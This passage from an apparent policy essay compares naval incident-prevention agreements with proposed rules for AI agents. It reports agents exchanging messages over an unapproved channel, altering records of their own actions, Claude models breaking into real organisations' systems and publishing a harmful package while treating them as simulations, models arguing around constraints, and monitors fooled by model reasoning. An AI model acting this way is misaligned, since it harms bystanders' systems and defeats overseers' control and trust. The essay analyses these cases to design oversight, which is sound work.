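A private line between competitors' agents could help them fix prices or hide a shared mistake from their principals. Reid and colleagues distinguish open agreement in messages from tacit collusion, in which agents learn to match each other's behavior, and from signals hidden in innocent-looking words or actions. Tacit collusion doesn't require such a line. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by about 36 percent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate.

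Refusing to build agents a hotline may not stop them from communicating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that during the July incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unapproved channel. An official hotline could still do harm, since agents could use it alongside an unapproved channel.

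The usual reply is that people can log and read every message. For that to work, the log must be stored where the agents can't change it, because some agents in the July incident altered the records of their own actions. The readers also need to be independent of the companies that run the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that price collusion usually benefits those companies and harms their customers, so employees may have little reason to report it. An outside auditor would have fewer such conflicts.

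A fixed form also limits how much information agents can hide in their messages. A message with four fields and 16 choices for each can convey at most 16 bits, the equivalent of 16 yes-or-no answers. Ten emergency calls a year would carry 160 bits, plus whatever the agents could signal by their timing. One message a minute would carry 23,040 bits a day, more than enough to fix prices. Frequent test messages would also give agents room for hidden signals, so an outsider or a random-number generator should choose their content.

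### Two security agents, each sure it is under attack

Suppose a payments company and its software supplier both use security agents. The supplier's agent notices odd requests from the payments company and scans the connection to find their source. The payments company's agent mistakes the scan for an attack and blocks some traffic. The supplier's agent interprets the block as the next stage of an attack on the supplier. Each agent is now close to cutting the connection, which would stop customers' payments for a day.

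A line like the one described above could handle the dispute as follows. The design and the times are illustrative.

| Time | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Pause | The payments agent slows the suspicious traffic and waits ten minutes before taking any step it cannot easily undo |
| 1 second | Authenticated query | It sends a signed form asking "Is this traffic yours?", with the time, network addresses and a case number |
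| 1 second | Human notice | The line alerts duty officers at both companies |
| Within 30 seconds | Answer | Software at the supplier checks the signature and the traffic log, then replies "ours", "not ours" or "checking" |
| Within 1 minute | Check | If the answer is "ours", the supplier's agent stops the scan and the payments agent watches whether the traffic stops |
| 10 minutes | Timeout | If the traffic has continued, the payments agent cuts the connection unless a duty officer has decided otherwise |

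The supplier's agent may send its own query at the same time. Each agent answers the other's query separately, so neither has to wait for the other. They also don't have to keep confirming each other's messages endlessly, like the two generals in Rubinstein's story, because the payments agent can see for itself that the scan has stopped.

Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the attack is real. Suppose that cutting the connection by mistake would cost $900,000, that ten more minutes would let a real attacker do $100,000 of damage, and that the query always clears up an honest mistake. On average, waiting then saves $900,000 × (1 − p) and costs $100,000 × p, so it is better whenever p is below 0.9. If the attacker could do $2.7 million of damage in ten minutes, waiting would be better only when p is below 0.25. The pause therefore makes most sense when slowing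 the traffic contains the damage.

The sequence is weakest when one side lies. An intruder who controls the supplier's systems, including its emergency key, can answer "ours" with a valid signature, stop the suspicious traffic and come back later by another route. To guard against this, the payments company could keep its limits in place until its duty officer has called the supplier on a number the two companies exchanged beforehand. That means some minutes of slow service after every honest mistake, and it fails if the person who answers is lying too.

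The supplier might also falsely answer "not ours" to hide an embarrassing error. The payments company would then cut the connection, as it would have without the line. Chan and colleagues suggest commitment devices, such as money held by a third party, to make agents' promises enforceable. A supplier that would lose a deposit if an auditor caught it lying would have a reason to tell the truth, but the deposit would not deter an intruder using the supplier's key.

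A company that has lost track of its own agents may also sincerely but wrongly reply "not ours". The July incident shows how long it can take to establish who is responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had no obvious company to ask. It could have asked every company on a shared register, but that might have alerted the attacker's owner that the intrusion had been noticed. A long pause would also have been a mistake, because the attack was real. Still, a quick and truthful answer would have been useful, because OpenAI could shut the agents down at their source, while Hugging Face could only defend itself against them.

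## Which features of the naval rules could carry over to AI agents?

The naval rules carry over most directly to uncrewed ships and aircraft, which meet the same rivals in the same places as crewed ones. For software agents, the most useful parts are the duty to keep clear of other people's operations and the practice of having working-level staff on each side report incidents to each other. The other rules depend on each side seeing what the other does, but the owner of a computer system often doesn't notice an intruder.

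### A drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea. U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) called the intercept unsafe and unprofessional. By the American account, the jets dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, after which US forces brought the drone down in the sea. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023) describes this as the first direct physical contact between the two militaries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia denied touching the drone. It said the drone was flying toward Russia's borders with its transponder off and had violated temporary boundaries Russia had set for its war, according to The Conversation.

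Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, argues in *Uncrewed but Confident*, an article for War on the Rocks, that the Russian conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had been crewed. That condition is necessary because Article I covers only manned military aircraft. However, according to the summary in the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), the duty of caution protects both aircraft and ships, while the bans on aerobatics and on dropping hazardous objects protect only ships. Dumping fuel on a crewed plane would therefore have broken the general duty of caution but no specific ban.

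If a drone isn't an aircraft under the agreement, a drone that buzzes a warship doesn't break the agreement's flying rules either. Lawyers could also argue about what counts as crewed, since people on the ground were flying the MQ-9. *From technology to law*, a legal study of sea drones, notes that the meaning of "manned" craft is disputed under current law.

Closing the gap might not have prevented the drone collision. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) concludes that measures of this kind probably wouldn't have, because an agreement can't stop a state that wants to violate it. Russian pilots had flown dangerously close even to crewed American ships and planes that the agreement did cover. An amendment would have given the US Navy a clear basis for a complaint, but the two navies are not known to have held a review since 2021.

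### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

In a January 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 agreement. It would set out in advance how autonomous military craft should behave when they meet. Such rules are needed because two programs written in secret by rival militaries may react to each other in ways that neither programmer foresaw, whereas a captain who sees another ship behaving oddly can work out what its crew is probably trying to do.

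CNAS turned the idea into specific rules for the United States and China. The 2014 memorandum between their defense ministries appears to exclude uncrewed warships, and its rules of courtesy assume that ships have crews. It includes a rule against shining lights at the other side's bridge, for instance, but no guidance on blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. CNAS would forbid both, reserve radio frequencies for communication between uncrewed and crewed craft, and ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed craft. Shugart also proposes a signal for a drone that has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer controls it.

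The rules could be introduced in stages. The United States would first declare, preferably with allies, that it will treat uncrewed craft as covered, then negotiate small amendments with China, and only later seek a fuller agreement. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time. This might make the rules easier to accept, but it would also let a government drop them in a crisis, when they matter most. CNAS tested the options in a tabletop exercise and warns that governments may do this because drones let them show resolve without risking lives.

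The most useful part of the study for AI agents is its distinction between conduct a rival can check and conduct it can't.

| A rival can usually check | A rival usually can't check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Whether a person or a program is in control |
| Markings and lights | When the craft is programmed to use force |
| Whether visible weapons are on board | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
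| What it broadcasts, by comparing this with radar | Which state owns it, if several states bought the same model |

Several proposals for autonomous weapons include a light or marking that shows when a craft is operating by itself. The signal is easy to see, but a rival can't tell whether it is accurate. A rule that a drone must stay behind a carrier during flying operations doesn't have this weakness, because it applies no matter who or what is steering.

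### Crewless cargo ships

Civilian shipping is further along. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). Governments will try it out before writing a binding version, which they expect to adopt by July 2030 and bring into force in January 2032. This is slower than planned, since in early 2024 CNAS expected voluntary guidance in 2025 and binding rules in 2028.

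Under the code, a ship's master always has overall responsibility for the ship, even when working from an office on land. That gives other ships someone to hold responsible when nobody is on the bridge. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of a late draft, found that the draft also covered autonomous ships with people aboard. But the code doesn't cover warships, and Shugart points out that the international collision rules on lights and sound signals, along with their definitions, still need changes before they fit uncrewed vessels.

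The same IMO meeting approved a new radio system for ships' tracking messages, with regulations due to take effect in 2028. Unlike the present system, it can authenticate messages, which makes it harder to fake a ship's position. Autonomous ships will need trustworthy messages like these to agree on which of them should turn.

One way to reach such an agreement is distributed local search. Each ship sends its neighbors its intended course and scores it on both the danger of collision and the length of any detour. It then looks for a better course, assuming the others keep to theirs, and tells them how much it could lower its score. The ship that can lower its score the most changes course while its neighbors hold theirs. In this illustration, three ships are heading for the same point.

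| Ship | Score on its present course | Score on its best alternative | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

After Ship A turns, all three ships recalculate, and B may no longer need to move. They repeat this until no ship can improve its score. Only one neighbor moves at a time, so the ships avoid the problem of two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping the same way.

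The method assumes that ships report honestly and use the same program. If A falsely reported a gain of zero, B would have to turn instead. Cargo companies have little reason to cheat, since a collision would cost them far more than a detour, but a warship trying to block a carrier would have good reason to. For rivals, a fixed rule about who gives way is safer because anyone with radar can see whether a ship obeyed it.

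### When Claude reached real systems

Software agents also had unplanned encounters in 2026. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

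| Model | What happened | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It took a real company for the fictional one, which had nearly the same name, and copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | It broke into unrelated systems near its target on the network | It recognized a real company and stopped |
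| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into an outside machine after trying and failing to quit the task | It used up its budget |

These encounters were between an agent and bystanders, so they can't show how two rival agents would treat each other. But they are incidents in the sense used for the two navies, since nobody at Anthropic had ordered an attack on these organizations. The open connection wasn't the only problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took a series of unauthorized actions.

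### The rules one by one

| Naval rule | Counterpart for software agents | What a violation looks like | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of the other side's operations | Use only systems the task names, and don't overload shared ones | Entry without permission, or a service that slows down | The system's owner |
| Signal intentions in a fixed vocabulary | Short coded notices such as "testing" or "withdrawing" | Conduct that doesn't match the notice | The receiver, if it can see the conduct |
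| Don't simulate attacks | No uninvited probing of defenses | Traffic that looks like preparation for an intrusion | The owner's security team |
| Give advance notice | Published times and network addresses for large tests | Test traffic that nobody announced | Anyone who compares traffic with notices |
| Report incidents at working level | One security team tells the other directly | Silence after a company finds an incident | An auditor with access to its records |
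| Review incidents regularly | The same teams meet in private | The same behavior after a complaint | Both teams |

The duty to keep clear would have helped most. None of the four sets of instructions stated which systems belonged to the exercise. Anthropic later replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it, and never without a reminder. So a rule given once at the start of a long task may not be enough. Ordinary software could repeat the rule before every outside connection or, better, block connections to any system not named in the task.

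A signal from the other side also worked. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of replays. When Anthropic added a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23 percent, and most of the remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages. The notice served a similar purpose to the warning flags that the USS Walker flew in 1967, which the Soviet captain ignored. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already recognized it as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

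Signals from the agents themselves would have been less useful. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, so it might well have announced an exercise while attacking a real system. A destroyer captain can see whether a carrier turns into the wind as signaled, but a server's owner can't easily check whether an agent believes its surroundings are real.

The navies banned simulated attacks because they worried that a simulation would look real. The 2026 cases involved the opposite mistake, with models treating real attacks as simulations. The ban is still clearly useful between companies, because uninvited probing looks the same to its target whether it is a test or the start of a break-in.

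Advance notice would not have prevented anything here, because Anthropic believed that the tests were sealed off from the internet and so had nothing to announce. A standing register of the addresses that testing companies use might have helped a victim find out whom to call afterward. Shugart's "gone rogue" signal would also be useful, but only once the company notices that it has lost control, which took Anthropic months.

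An agreement for agents should also require that every agent have a working way to break off. The navies never needed this rule because a captain can always turn away from an encounter, but an agent may have no way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, and a fault in the test software prevented it each time. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and let it quit for a good reason without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target.

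The *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), which the two governments signed in June 1989, is a closer precedent for working-level contact than the 1972 agreement. One of its clauses dealt with interference in each other's command networks. Troops who detected interference could tell the other side, which had to end it quickly if it found that its own forces were the cause. This is nearly the same exchange as one company asking another "Is this traffic yours?" The clause didn't require proof of intent, so a side could stop the interference without admitting to an attack.

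### Can public reports replace the annual review?

AI companies have no annual meeting like the navies' reviews, but in July 2026 public reporting served part of the same purpose. Two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day it found three incidents, the oldest from April. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look.

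Reports written that quickly can be wrong. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and suggested that the models had arguably been reasonable to think they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September. Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and other copies of the model recognized most of that evidence as real when they saw it piece by piece. The first search had also missed the fourth incident, from January. To look for others, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no more of similar severity.

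A regular review would give companies a reason to return to the first account of an incident and correct it. Anthropic has arranged something like this by giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. But METR is examining one company's conduct, whereas in the naval reviews the side that had been harassed attended and brought its own photographs.

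The other difference is publicity. Soviet admirals could admit faults because no newspaper would report them. Anthropic published its July account for customers, rivals and journalists, and used part of it to explain how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. TechSpot reported that the company's models "went rogue". A company that expects such coverage has a reason to choose the mildest accurate description, or to report only what others are likely to discover.

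The two methods would work best together. Security teams from AI companies and the services their agents use most could meet privately to review logs, including those of near misses. They would still publish serious incidents, because customers and the public have a stake in these that they didn't have in minor naval incidents, such as a searchlight shone at a ship's bridge. Private meetings between competitors could also lead to collusion, so an outside auditor should attend.

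### Do the conditions for naval success hold?

The 1972 agreement had two parties, and each could recognize the other's ships, whereas thousands of companies run software agents. But a few developers make the most capable models, and their agents often use the same large services, such as software repositories and cloud providers. All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. An agreement among a dozen developers and services would be closer to the naval model than one open to every company that runs agents.

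Repeated encounters restrain AI developers more than they restrain agents. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, each with no memory of the others. A copy that will never meet its victim again has nothing to lose from a bad reputation, but its developer does if others can trace the conduct back to it. Developers can also respond to a complaint more easily than navies can, because they can change the model that every copy uses, while an admiral has to retrain pilots one at a time. In simulated versions of the hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Those rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the models, and the later models took such actions only after correctly stating that the scenario was simulated.

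Visibility is a much bigger problem. The Soviet ships that harassed American ones were in plain view, but the two victims that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. In the earlier example of two navies, if every violation was noticed, restraint was worthwhile for a navy that put a weight of at least 1/2 on the next encounter. If victims notice only one violation in twenty, the required weight rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. Few companies racing to release products are likely to be that patient. Records of what agents do are more complete than a radar plot, but the company that runs the agent usually holds them. Restraint therefore depends on companies searching their own logs and reporting what they find, or on auditors who can search those logs.

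Professional pride carries over in part. Agents have no careers or standing to protect, but the engineers who run and defend these systems do, and many already examine failures without looking for someone to blame. Security teams might value direct contact with their counterparts, as the Soviet navy did, but their companies' lawyers may tell them to say nothing.

The naval rules worked on the high seas, which belong to nobody, and broke down in the waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea. Their most important condition, unowned space, fits software worst, because nearly every computer belongs to someone. When an agent enters a private system without permission, the owner wants it to leave, not to follow rules for a safer encounter. Naval-style rules better suit places that many agents may lawfully use, such as public repositories, online marketplaces and shared networks. Mythos 5 published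 its package in such a place. The other three incidents were break-ins, for which a rule against entry is better than a rule about keeping a safe distance.

### Following the letter of a rule

An agent could also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Human captains did this when their shadowing ships stayed on a carrier's starboard side and claimed the right of way. There is evidence from training that AI models do it too. Anthropic flagged about 2 to 3 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes because the model had recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it, and in about an eighth of those episodes it had found a loophole. In a later stress test, a model reasoned that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

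In 1971, Soviet and American negotiators had to choose between fixed distances and a general duty to stay well clear. Rules for AI agents involve a similar choice. A fixed limit might be 100 requests a minute to another company's server. Software can check this instantly, and the agent has nothing to interpret. But if a company runs 50 copies and each sends 99 requests a minute, the server receives 4,950 a minute while every copy obeys the rule. The limit would have to apply to the company as a whole, and the company could then look for another loophole.

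A general duty not to hinder other people's systems covers the 50 copies without extra wording. But it relies on judgment, which failed in the Mythos 5 case. In replays, Anthropic added evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but went ahead just as often. Telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from using that route, though in 22 percent of replays it went looking for a simulated one.

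Agents therefore seem to need more fixed limits than naval officers did, enforced by software outside the agent. The general duty should remain, mainly as a standard for judging the company afterward. A limit can also trigger a question instead of a ban, like the distances in the British–Russian protocol of 2021. An agent approaching its request limit would have to pause and notify both companies' staff, so it would gain less by staying just below the limit.

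Whoever judges an agent's conduct should look first at its actions. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the monitor, like the model, treated everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. With the internal research model, however, the actions looked so much like a normal exercise that the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't mentioned it.
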